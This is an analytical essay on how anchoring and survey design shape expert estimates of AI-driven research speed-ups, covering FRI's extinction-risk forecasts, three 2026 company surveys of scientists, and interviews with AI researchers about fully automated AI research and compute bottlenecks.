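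Some of that variation suggests that anchoring is a problem for surveys about AI. The meta-analysis finds smaller or no effects when the anchor is a random number or measures something different from the quantity in question. *Anchoring in economics*, which combines 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, finds only a moderate overall effect, but a larger one when the anchors are not random. Absurd anchors, such as the famous wheel of fortune, are generally weaker. A speed-up taken from the scientific literature, in the same unit as the answer and shown by the people asking the question, has none of the features that weaken anchoring.

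The available evidence suggests that expertise only partly protects people from anchoring. Calculated from Northcraft and Neale's figures, the anchoring index was 0.48 for students and 0.41 for estate agents. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 for estate agents. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, lists knowledge as one of the factors that reduce the effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about the subject. But the experimenters could not assign that feeling at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

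An expert's knowledge probably matters more than their job title in resisting a suggested number, but no expert has experience of research with the kind of AI that these surveys describe. Strong opinions may not help experts resist it either. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* cites an experiment in which Swiss students saw a high or a low proposal for the number of immigrants to admit, and the proposal influenced students across the political spectrum.

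### Why the answers move

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. On this account, someone who sees 100x works down through 80x and 50x until she reaches a number that no longer seems absurd, while someone who sees 2x works up and stops at the lower edge of what she finds plausible. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people stop early because large adjustments feel extreme. Its experiments used the last digit of participants' phone numbers to vary what counted as a large adjustment. Participants could see that the digit was meaningless, but it still affected how far they moved from the anchor.

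The adjustment account implies that people move in one direction, from the anchor towards their answer. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, and found no evidence for it. However, the metastudy finds that cognitive load (a second task that occupies people's attention) increases anchoring, as expected if adjusting takes effort. It concludes that its results fit both adjustment and an account based on random noise in people's judgements better than they fit the main rival.

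According to that rival, the selective accessibility hypothesis, the comparison changes what people remember. A respondent who considers whether AI could analyse data 100 times faster will look for ways this could be true. She recalls the script that finished overnight, but not the three weeks she spent finding out why two datasets used different gene names. Her later estimate then rests on a biased sample of her own experience. If this hypothesis is right, the anchor has changed what she believes, at least for a while.

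Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed a different mechanism, in which the anchor changes only how people use the response scale. After seeing 100x, a respondent may find 20x modest and write "20x" for the same imagined future she would otherwise have called "5x". Frederick and Mochon found that a number shown beforehand changed answers on the same scale but not related judgements on other scales. A speed-up survey could check for this by also asking how many months the project would take with AI. Someone who answers 20x for a 40-month project but says it would still take eight months has given answers that differ by a factor of four, and the months are probably closer to what she has in mind.

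Even without an explicit anchor, people can attach surprising numbers to words. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist, recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and put it at perhaps 15%. Karger points out that 15% may be low in some contexts but is very high for extinction.

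### When moving towards the number is reasonable

Another explanation is that respondents reasonably treat the suggested number as evidence. They assume that the survey's organisers had a reason for choosing it. The higher of two listing prices suggests a better house, and a respondent who knows little about a quantity should use that kind of information. The weaker effects of random numbers support this explanation, as does the metastudy's finding that anchors had less effect when they were less diagnostic, meaning less informative about the right answer. But the explanation can't account for the demand's influence on the judges, who knew that it came from dice they had just thrown.

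The influence of a published speed-up is much harder to classify as bias than the influence of a dice throw, because respondents should take evidence into account. Suppose a biologist's own estimate is 4x, but she could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. She then reads that the literature supports 100x, a figure she considers equally uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, she should answer 20x, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale (√(4 × 100) = 20). This gives the anchor a weight of 0.5, about the same as the index in the invented example, even though her reasoning is sound.

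Each number should be weighted by its reliability, which statisticians calculate as one over the square of its uncertainty. If the biologist's uncertainty about her own figure is twice as large, measured in logarithms, as her uncertainty about the published one, the published figure should get a weight of 4/5, and her answer should be about 53x. An index of 0.8 would be correct here, though it would be alarming in an experiment with dice.

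This calculation assumes that the published figure fairly measures what she was asked about. The biomedical questionnaire quoted only the large speed-ups, so even someone who updated sensibly on them would give too high an estimate. Whether the evidence was representative matters more than whether a psychologist would call the result bias.

Showing respondents a suggested number also creates a double-counting problem. If they move halfway towards 100x because that is a literature review's estimate, their answers partly repeat the review. An analyst who then cites those answers as independent support for the review is using the same evidence twice.

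A survey could separate learning from anchoring by giving two groups the same number, telling one that it came from the literature and the other that a computer drew it at random. If the first group's answers shifted further toward the number, the extra shift would be a response to the evidence. Any shift in the second group would be harder to justify, because a random number is not evidence.

### Example odds and the risk of extinction

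The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger is research director, found a similar and very large effect while studying risks from AI. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. FRI also put similar questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the medians of the experts and the superforecasters.

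FRI then asked the same people again after showing them eight or ten examples of events with known low probabilities. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million.

The examples may not explain the whole change. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that the answer format had also changed, from percentages to odds. One thought that percentages keep people's answers between 1 and 99, while another suspected that the very unlikely examples had more effect than the format. To separate the two explanations, the second commenter suggested comparing a version that stated rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, with a version that stated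 only fairly common events as odds.

FRI's follow-up shows that the examples matter at least somewhat. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may not have known how to tell one in a million from one in a hundred million. Or, as Karger suggests, they may have chosen the smallest number listed just to say that the risk was very low. In that case, their answers are closer to a verbal rating than to a probability.

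As of the September 2024 interview, FRI had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity in the same discussion, expected them to be less affected, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but another participant replied that an effect a thousand times smaller could still change the estimates drastically.

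Few people have an intuition for the difference between a 50x and a 500x research speed-up, just as few have one for the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million. A list of examples could therefore strongly affect their answers, and could also help them. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to one in 70,000. Karger put the correct figure at around one in 50,000.

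One lucky guess proves very little, as Karger acknowledges, and FRI was still testing whether such examples improve accuracy in general. But Rodriguez usefully asked whether stings were more or less common than lightning deaths, instead of drifting towards that number, and her estimate went well past it. The comparison works because people count deaths from lightning. A biologist who tries it with a published figure of 100x has to compare her project with a result that may itself be a rough estimate.

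### What organisers can do about it

Some obvious precautions against anchoring do little. Forewarning people about it did not reduce it in three replications with 657 participants (Röseler, 2024). The replications also found no effect of cognitive load, contrary to the metastudy, and Röseler advises caution about such findings in general. According to the metastudy, incentives and a page break between the anchor and the question have little or no effect. Organisers also cannot simply recruit people who resist anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that scores of individual susceptibility are too unreliable for this.

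The simplest protection against anchoring is to collect an answer before showing any reference value. FRI's survey did this, so people's first answers could be compared with their later ones. Answering first did not stop them from being swayed, since the same people later changed their estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Organisers therefore need to report both answers separately. The first answer records what people thought before seeing the evidence, and the change shows how much the evidence or the anchor moved them.

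Anchoring also affects first answers, because people produce their own starting points. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. Respondents who judge a project task by task could similarly anchor on the speed-up of the first task they consider, even if a later task takes most of the time.

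Tversky and Kahneman also attribute people's excessive confidence in plans to anchoring. In an experiment they cite, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, which has a probability of 0.48, to betting on drawing one once from a bag with 50% red marbles. They seem to have started from the 90% chance of each draw. People could make the same mistake when estimating whether a research project will succeed if AI has to complete nine tasks in a row.

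Showing several reference values gives respondents a sense of the range and stops a single number from defining the scale. However, FRI's follow-up suggests that the ends of the list become anchors. A list for a speed-up survey should therefore include small measured gains as well as very large ones, with an explanation of how researchers obtained each. With a range from 1.3x to 225x, respondents who expect little speed-up have a suitable number to choose.

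Random assignment is the only way to measure the effect within the survey itself, though it doesn't remove it. It requires more people than many expert surveys have. By a standard calculation, a survey needs about 25 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.825 standard deviations, the average in the meta-analysis. Splitting eight biomedical researchers into two groups of four would usually have failed to detect even a strong anchoring effect. Organisers of small surveys could still run the experiment on a larger group of less senior scientists, though the results would only suggest how the wording affects the experts.

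Surveys can also ask respondents to "consider the opposite" by listing reasons why the suggested number might be wrong before they answer. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tried this with car experts who estimated the value of a used car after hearing a high or a low price. Experts who first argued against the price moved less towards it. Anchoring effects were also smaller with debiasing interventions in both the meta-analysis and the metastudy. The metastudy's evidence is stronger because it tested the interventions experimentally. In a speed-up survey, the list needs to include reasons why the number might be too high and reasons why it might be too low, because a one-sided list, like the one in the biomedical questionnaire, could replace one bias with another.

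Morgan advises asking for the extremes of a range before the best estimate, which addresses anchors that come from the respondent. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, it misses about 30% of the time in most studies. They attribute this partly to anchoring, because people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough from it. Asking for the extremes first should help, but their main supporting experiment compares two forms of the question and doesn't vary the order in which people give their extremes and best estimate.

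In that experiment, one group considered 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each, they named a value that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or too low. The values were wrong in this way 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds for each. If the form of the question made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. On average, it gave a 34% probability to events that happened 26% of the time. So people were overconfident when they supplied the number, and somewhat too cautious when they judged one that the experimenters supplied.

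The answer categories in a probability question can also act as anchors. Forecasting tournaments often divide the possible outcomes into ranges and ask for the probability of each (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*). For speed-ups, ranges of 1–2x, 2–5x and above 5x suggest a very different future from ranges of 1–10x, 10–100x and above 100x. Even a single threshold may matter. Suppose experts would name 100x when asked for the speed-up that AI has a 10% chance of exceeding. If speed-up questions work like Tversky and Kahneman's, the same experts might say 25% when asked how likely AI is to exceed 100x.

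## Scientists' expectations in three 2026 company surveys

Between September and November 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use AI. Google surveyed 637 scientists, OpenAI 251 and Anthropic 528, far more than the eight biomedical researchers in the Vienna survey. All three companies sell AI to scientists.

In the best-known results, scientists say they already save nearly seven hours per week (Google), 98% of scientists expect faster discovery (OpenAI), and an economic model yields a sixteenfold increase in scientific output (Anthropic).

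### OpenAI's ten-year question

OpenAI found its respondents through ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a programme that gives scientists free access to its more capable models. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 participants. Of these participants, 251 (about 14%) also answered a survey, according to a Chinese news report on the study, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026).

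The survey asked respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI and to estimate how long it would take with AI. The table's shares come from the percentages EconoTimes reports for the 250 people who answered, and the speed-ups are calculated from the years.

| Time saved | Time still needed | Speed-up | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 years | 3 years or less | 3.3x or more | 54 | 21.6% |
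| 3–6 years | 4–7 years | 1.4–2.5x | 126 | 50.4% |
| Less than 3 years | More than 7 years | Less than 1.4x | 64 | 25.6% |
| None | 10 years or more | 1x or less | 6 | 2.4% |

OpenAI's public summary, *Science at the Frontier*, highlights that 98% of respondents expect some time saving. Someone who expects the discovery after nine years, a speed-up of 1.1x, counts the same as someone who expects it after a month. The median respondent expects to save three to six years, a speed-up of 1.4x to 2.5x. OpenAI could equally have reported that 78% of respondents expect a speed-up of 2.5x or less.

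The expected speed-up is close to what the same people say they already get from AI. They estimated that the work they do with AI would take 1.9 times as long without it, at the same quality. This is an average across eight research activities, and 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), another Chinese report, gives a range from 1.35x for administration to 2.83x for research software. The question asks about the work people do now that they have AI, which tends to give a higher figure than asking about the work they used to do, as in METR's example of the software engineer.

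Respondents may expect AI to improve but think that experiments, funding and peer review will hold discoveries back. They may also have been thinking of today's ChatGPT. Neither EconoTimes nor 智东西 mentions that the question specified how capable the AI would be. Research that starts now and takes several years to produce a discovery would benefit from every new model released during that time, but a respondent could easily have overlooked this.

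The ten-year figure gives everyone the same baseline, and years are easier to imagine than ratios. But no speed-up can save more than ten years, so the largest speed-ups are hard to tell apart. A 10x speed-up would shorten the ten years to one, and a 100x speed-up would shorten them to about five weeks, yet both fall into the same group as 3.3x. The results therefore don't show whether any of the 54 most optimistic respondents expect something like the hundredfold speed-up in the Vienna questionnaire.

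The ten-year figure may also affect what respondents imagine, since a discovery that takes a decade probably involves a series of experiments, several grants and some dead ends. They might have given a larger speed-up for a six-month data analysis. Respondents could also have anchored on ten years and underestimated the time AI would save.

If respondents chose from these ranges, the options may have made saving three to six years, which half of them chose, look like a moderate answer. If they instead entered a number and OpenAI grouped the answers later, publishing the numbers would reveal much more. The breakdown also doesn't separate people who expect AI to delay discoveries from those who expect no effect.

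According to 智东西, 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expect the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. This order is plausible, since mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, but the groups must be small. If 30 mathematicians answered, for example, 31% would be about nine people.

Respondents mostly justified their optimism by pointing to faster work on research tasks. Of the 367 reasons that OpenAI found in 224 written answers, 52% were about completing research tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions and 14% about exploring a wider range of questions. But Liao and colleagues themselves warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

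### What it means to survey only users

OpenAI's respondents had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI. Scientists who had tried ChatGPT and found it useless would be unlikely to apply, so the sample leaves out most of the people likely to give a pessimistic answer.

How much this matters depends on the question. Users are the right people to ask how much time ChatGPT saves them, because nobody else has the experience. Even so, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whose comments 许 reports, doubts their estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity poorly. But an expert elicitation on how soon a discovery will arrive in a whole field should include sceptics.

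Other scientists are considerably less enthusiastic. In a poll of 1,907 scientists by the journal *Nature*, reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 23% thought AI was having a positive effect on research and 31% thought the effect was negative. The poll asked about AI's present effect, and scientists who dislike that effect may still expect AI to speed up discovery. But OpenAI's 2.4% doesn't mean that hardly any scientists have doubts.

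OpenAI has an interest in the results. All three authors work for the company, one as a paid contractor. According to its *Science* news page, OpenAI announced an expansion of free access to 200,000 researchers on the day it published the summary. This interest may explain why the company emphasised the 98% instead of the median, but it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

### Google's seven hours and the growing backlog

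Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, asked scientists what had already changed in their work. Google recruited respondents through online panels rather than from the users of its own product. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that this method may still have attracted too many frequent AI users. Only 7% of the sample use AI rarely or never.

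On average, respondents said that AI saves them just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, the same work would then take 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2x. This seems to conflict with the 1.9x from OpenAI's survey, but the two figures fit together if AI helps with only part of the week:

**15 hours / 1.9 = about 8 hours, which saves 7**

The other 25 hours of the week stay the same. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the companies asked different people, but it shows how doing some tasks almost twice as fast can make the whole working week only slightly more productive.

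Some of the saved time goes into checking what the AI produced. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, subtracting a quarter would reduce the saving to about five hours and the speed-up to 1.15x. This loss is small, but it would grow as AI took over more work. If AI could save 30 of the 40 hours, the speed-up would be 4x without checking, but only 2.3x if checking still took a quarter of the saved time.

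OpenAI's study is also evidence that checking matters. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something. In the survey, the most commonly named difficulty was the time needed to check and correct its output, which 45% of respondents named.

Better models should reduce the need for some of this checking, but not all of it. Codreanu says in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that he doesn't expect the burden to disappear, because replication and clinical testing are central to science. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it.

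In Google's survey, about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

A growing backlog can lengthen the time from an idea to its result, even when AI speeds up part of the research. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. AI then helps it come up with twenty, a task speed-up of 2x, but it can still test only ten, so it gets no more results than before. After a year, 120 hypotheses are waiting, and if the laboratory tests them in order, a new one has to wait another year.

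A laboratory would choose the most promising hypotheses to test, so a longer list could lead to better discoveries from the same number of experiments. The size of this benefit can't be determined from the survey, because Codreanu told Gamble that the team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses. He suspects that many are worth considering. However, about half of the respondents said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, which would reduce the benefit.

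There is good evidence that research bottlenecks have moved to the laboratory, but it is easy to overstate. More than half of the respondents did not report that their bottleneck had moved downstream. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter said their constraints were in physical experiments or data collection, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory loses staff or funding. OpenAI's survey let scientists choose up to three limits on their work, and 52% chose time or staffing, 44% funding, and 26% difficulty in validating or reproducing results.

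Saving seven hours of desk work shortens only the compressible part of the time formula, so it may not finish a project any sooner if experiments set the pace. Automated laboratories could shorten more of the project, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Google develops the Gemini models, so it has the same commercial reason as OpenAI to report large benefits. The findings about checking and backlogs are more believable because they don't obviously help to sell Gemini.

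### How Anthropic turns tasks into a speed-up

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses 207,049 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, a questionnaire and an economic model. The 528 people who answered the questionnaire were mostly life and health scientists who already knew AI well, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the calculation started from a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 disciplines. The team ranked the tasks by how well AI can do them, comparing two tasks at a time, the way chess ratings rank players by the results of their games.

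The questionnaire described AI's involvement in a task using five levels, from none to full automation. Anthropic treated these levels as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours and used the ranking to assign a level to each task. By this method, today's AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%.

The next step converts hours into money. Anthropic assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the AI needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour. It therefore costs $6 to replace work worth $95. The model then estimates how much more research the same budget could pay for. If research always needs its tasks in the same proportions, the calculation is simple:

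**output gain = 1 / (share left to people + share taken over × 6/95)**

The formula gives 1/(0.48 + 0.033), or 1.95x, when AI takes over 52% of hours, and 1.34x when it takes over 27%. For today's AI, Anthropic's full model gives similar results of 2.02x for statistics and 1.35x for the arts.

新智元 reports three scenarios. The first assumes that all scientists use today's AI as far as its abilities allow.

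| Scenario | Fields with little physical work | Laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI, used everywhere | 1.96x in computer science | 1.41x in chemistry |
| AI does 75% of non-physical work | About 6x in economics, 8x in computer science | 2–3x |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15–16x | 3–4x |

The questionnaire ratings matter for the first scenario, and converting them into percentages is a weak point. A respondent who says AI could do most of a task might mean 60% of the hours or 90%. By the formula above, 60% gives an output gain of 2.3x and 90% gives 6.4x. The high figures for statistics and computer science also depend on applying the ratings to fields where few respondents work.

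The usage data show what scientists use Claude for, not how much it speeds up their work. Data analysis accounts for 34% of research sessions in Claude and 48% in Claude Code, its programming tool. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounts for only 4% and 2%, although respondents considered it the most important activity for discovery. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that scientists use Claude most where it performs well. The first scenario therefore describes what could happen if adoption caught up with ability.

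### Where the sixteenfold figure comes from

The maximum gain is the ratio of the two costs. If AI replaces every hour of human work, the cost of a task falls from $95 to $6, and the same budget buys 95/6 = 15.8 times as much. No scientist estimated that research would go sixteen times faster. If AI cost half as much, the maximum gain would rise to about 32x. If AI took a full hour to replace a human hour, it would fall to 95/30, or 3.2x.

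The ceiling also assumes that nobody checks the AI's work. If people still spent 5% of the original hours on each task, the gain would drop from 15.8x to 9.1x, and with 10%, to 6.4x. Google's respondents currently check AI output so much that even 10% may be too low for work that matters. An AI that could do entire projects might need less supervision, but its mistakes would be harder to find.

In laboratory fields the result depends mainly on physical work, which takes up about 40% of researchers' hours in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science. If this work has to grow in proportion to the rest, fully automating the other 60% gives a gain of only 2.3x. Under the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used for AI research, the gain would be 5.2x. Anthropic's three- to fourfold gain lies between the two, so its model evidently allows plentiful automated thinking to partly make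 up for limited laboratory work. That may be right, for example if better planning avoids useless experiments, but none of these surveys measures how far this works in practice.

The eightfold gain for computer science in the second scenario depends even more on such an assumption. With fixed proportions, handing 75% of the hours to AI gives only 3.4x. Reaching 8x at the same costs would require AI to take over about 93% of the hours, or research to shift heavily towards the tasks AI has made cheap.

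Anthropic's figures also describe how much research a fixed budget would produce, not how soon a given project would end. Waiting for patients or mice takes many months but few working hours, so this non-compressible time hardly affects a model built on hours. Radar Digital notes that the model also doesn't fully account for equipment and materials. Three times as many mouse studies, for example, would need roughly three times as many mice.

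In the questionnaire, about 40% of scientists also said they think AI will be able to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and 64% said by 2035, while 16% think it will never happen. These answers suggest when respondents would consider something like the third scenario possible. They don't indicate whether output would then rise sixteenfold, because that figure comes from the assumed costs.

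Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a commercial interest in how scientists see AI. Anthropic describes faster scientific progress as a core part of its mission, and in June 2026 it launched Claude Science, an application for researchers. Its choice of assumptions therefore deserves more attention than its sample size, since surveying ten times as many scientists would not change the 16x figure.

### Expectations, reported gains and calculations

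The figures from the three studies look comparable once they all appear as multiples, but they answer different questions.

| Figure | Source | Type | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4–2.5x (median) | OpenAI | Expectation | Time to an important discovery |
| 1.9x | OpenAI | Self-reported present gain | Time for research tasks |
| About 1.2x | Google | Self-reported present gain, converted from seven hours | Working time per week |
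| 1.35–2.02x | Anthropic | Calculation for today's AI | Research output for the same budget |
| 15–16x | Anthropic | Calculation for full automation | Research output for the same budget |

The low figures don't show that scientists reject the high ones. In OpenAI's survey, 69% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expected the ten-year discovery to take at least four years with AI, a speed-up of at most 2.5x. Anthropic's third scenario gives the same fields 15–16x, but it assumes an AI that does all of their non-physical work, while OpenAI's respondents could imagine whatever AI they liked. A mathematician could accept Anthropic's calculation and still answer "five years" to OpenAI if she doubts that such an AI will arrive in time to help.

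## AI researchers interviewed about fully automated AI research

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI would improve if AI did all of the research. Unlike OpenAI, they specified what the AI could do. The interviews took place in March 2024, when AI tools mostly helped programmers write short pieces of code.

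### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee of the company. Each copy is as able as the person it replaces and can do anything that person could do with a computer and the internet, but it thinks 30 times as fast. Together the copies provide 30 × 30 = 900 times as much cognitive labour. The computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional computers, so they don't use any of it.

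The interviewer first asked about a project from the respondent's own past, as the Vienna questionnaire did with biomedical researchers. The project had to have lasted at least a month. Respondents estimated how long it would have taken with the copies and named the obstacles that would have kept it from going even faster. The interviewer asked whether the copies could find a way around each obstacle, and then whether they could also have made the project better.

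The interview turned to AI research as a whole only after that. Respondents estimated how long it would take, in the scenario, to make the progress that would normally take three, ten and thirty years. If they mentioned computing power as a limit, the interviewer went through a list of ways to get more out of it, skipping any they had already raised.

### The answers behind "2 to 20 times"

Forethought summarises the estimates for overall progress as 2x to 20x. The appendix gives each person's answers, from which the table calculates the speed-ups.

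| Researcher | Own project | Time for overall progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5x; 2–2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 2–10x | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 8–11x, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10x; 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3x; 5–10x |

The 20x estimate is one person's answer about sixty years of progress, a period that isn't in the interview script. No other overall estimate exceeds 10x, and one is below 2x. The median is 3.3x if we use each person's answer for the period closest to ten years.

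Respondents also disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress in less than four months, but expected the next seven years' worth to take another 2.7 to 3.7 years, a speed-up of only about 2x to 2.5x. This fits one respondent's argument that the copies would soon run out of easy improvements and then need more computing power to find others. Researcher 1 instead expected the speed-up to rise from 1.5x over three years to 3x over thirty. Another respondent gave a possible reason for such a rise. They thought a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would probably come within three to ten years, and that the copies would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

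The numbers are rough. Researcher 5 thought three years of progress would take one year and ten years of progress would take "1 or 2". If ten years of progress took only one year, the last seven of those ten would take no time. Such imprecision is normal in conversation, and the respondents stressed how uncertain they were.

### Why 900 times the labour gives so small a multiple

Most of the five researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips calculate faster. One respondent said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, so adding a lot of labour would not speed up research enormously.

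The time formula shows how strongly this limits a project. Suppose running experiments takes two thirds of the time and everything else becomes 30 times faster:

**1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/30) = about 1.5x**

This is Researcher 1's estimate for their own project. If experiments take only 7% of the time, the result is Researcher 4's:

**1 / (0.07 + 0.93/30) = about 10x**

The two may therefore agree completely about the copies and simply have had different projects in mind.

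The calculation uses 30 rather than 900 because extra copies help only with work that can be divided. If each step of an argument depends on the last, 30 copies finish it no sooner than one. One respondent doubted that more researchers would produce proportionally more research, because the copies might create work for each other, such as code review. Researcher 3 was more hopeful and thought an eight-month project might take as little as two to seven days. That speed-up of roughly 35x to 120x would require the copies to divide the work well and spend far less time on experiments.

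A second reason applies to overall progress. As in Cotra's estimate, part of this progress comes from more computing power for training, which grows no faster in the scenario than before. If ten years of progress happen in three, the companies get only three years of growth in computing power, and better algorithms have to make up for the other seven. If half of normal progress comes from computing power and half from algorithms, an overall speed-up of 3.3x requires algorithms to improve 5.7 times as fast, and 20x requires 39 times as fast.

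Kwa applied a Cobb-Douglas function to Anthropic in which labour had a weight of 0.55. With that weight, 900 times the labour would make research on algorithms 42 times as fast, slightly more than Researcher 3's 20x requires. The median answer of 3.3x implies a weight of about 0.25. A respondent can therefore fully accept the 900-fold workforce and still expect a small multiple, if they think computing power matters about three times as much as labour.

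In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. They collected data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Labour and computing power can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but at 0, adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other.

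Their first model, which counts all research computing power alike, gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. If labour and computing power have equal weight, 900 times the labour increases research effort about 300-fold in the first model and hardly at all in the second. Both estimates are based on just 27 observations and assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time.

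In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues called the evidence on this question mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They consider it unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models, since researchers can already predict some results from very small ones. They also list training runs, which can take three months or more, as a separate limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues likewise treat computing power for experiments and for training as separate bottlenecks in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

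OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an unplanned test that provides some evidence that experiments compete for computing power. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, computing power used for reinforcement learning with models of this class fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments to run, as the respondent with the backlog would have expected. These figures don't measure how much those experiments contributed to progress.

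### Getting more out of the same computers

Respondents who expected larger gains thought that the copies would waste less computing power. The interviewer asked about four ways to reduce this waste. The first three columns below cover only the experimental part of a project, while the last covers the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
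|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 1.5–2x | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs | About the same as no bugs |
| 3 | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x | 10–100x |
| 4 | 2–5x | 2–5x | "Massively" faster | Matters little |
| 5 | 1.05x | 1.1–1.15x | 1.15–1.2x | 1.05x |

The estimates for bugs range from 5% to fivefold, partly perhaps because respondents understood the word differently. In the narrow sense, a bug is a coding error, and large experiments lose little time to these because researchers usually test the code on a small scale first. A broader definition could also include running an experiment and realising afterwards that the question was misguided. One respondent expected a significant gain if every experiment avoided subtle mistakes of this kind.

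Respondents who saw little to gain from better experiment design thought that competent researchers already choose their experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. But one respondent suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case AI copies that recognised them more often could achieve a lot with the same chips. Another suggestion was that AI could read the entire research literature, which no person can.

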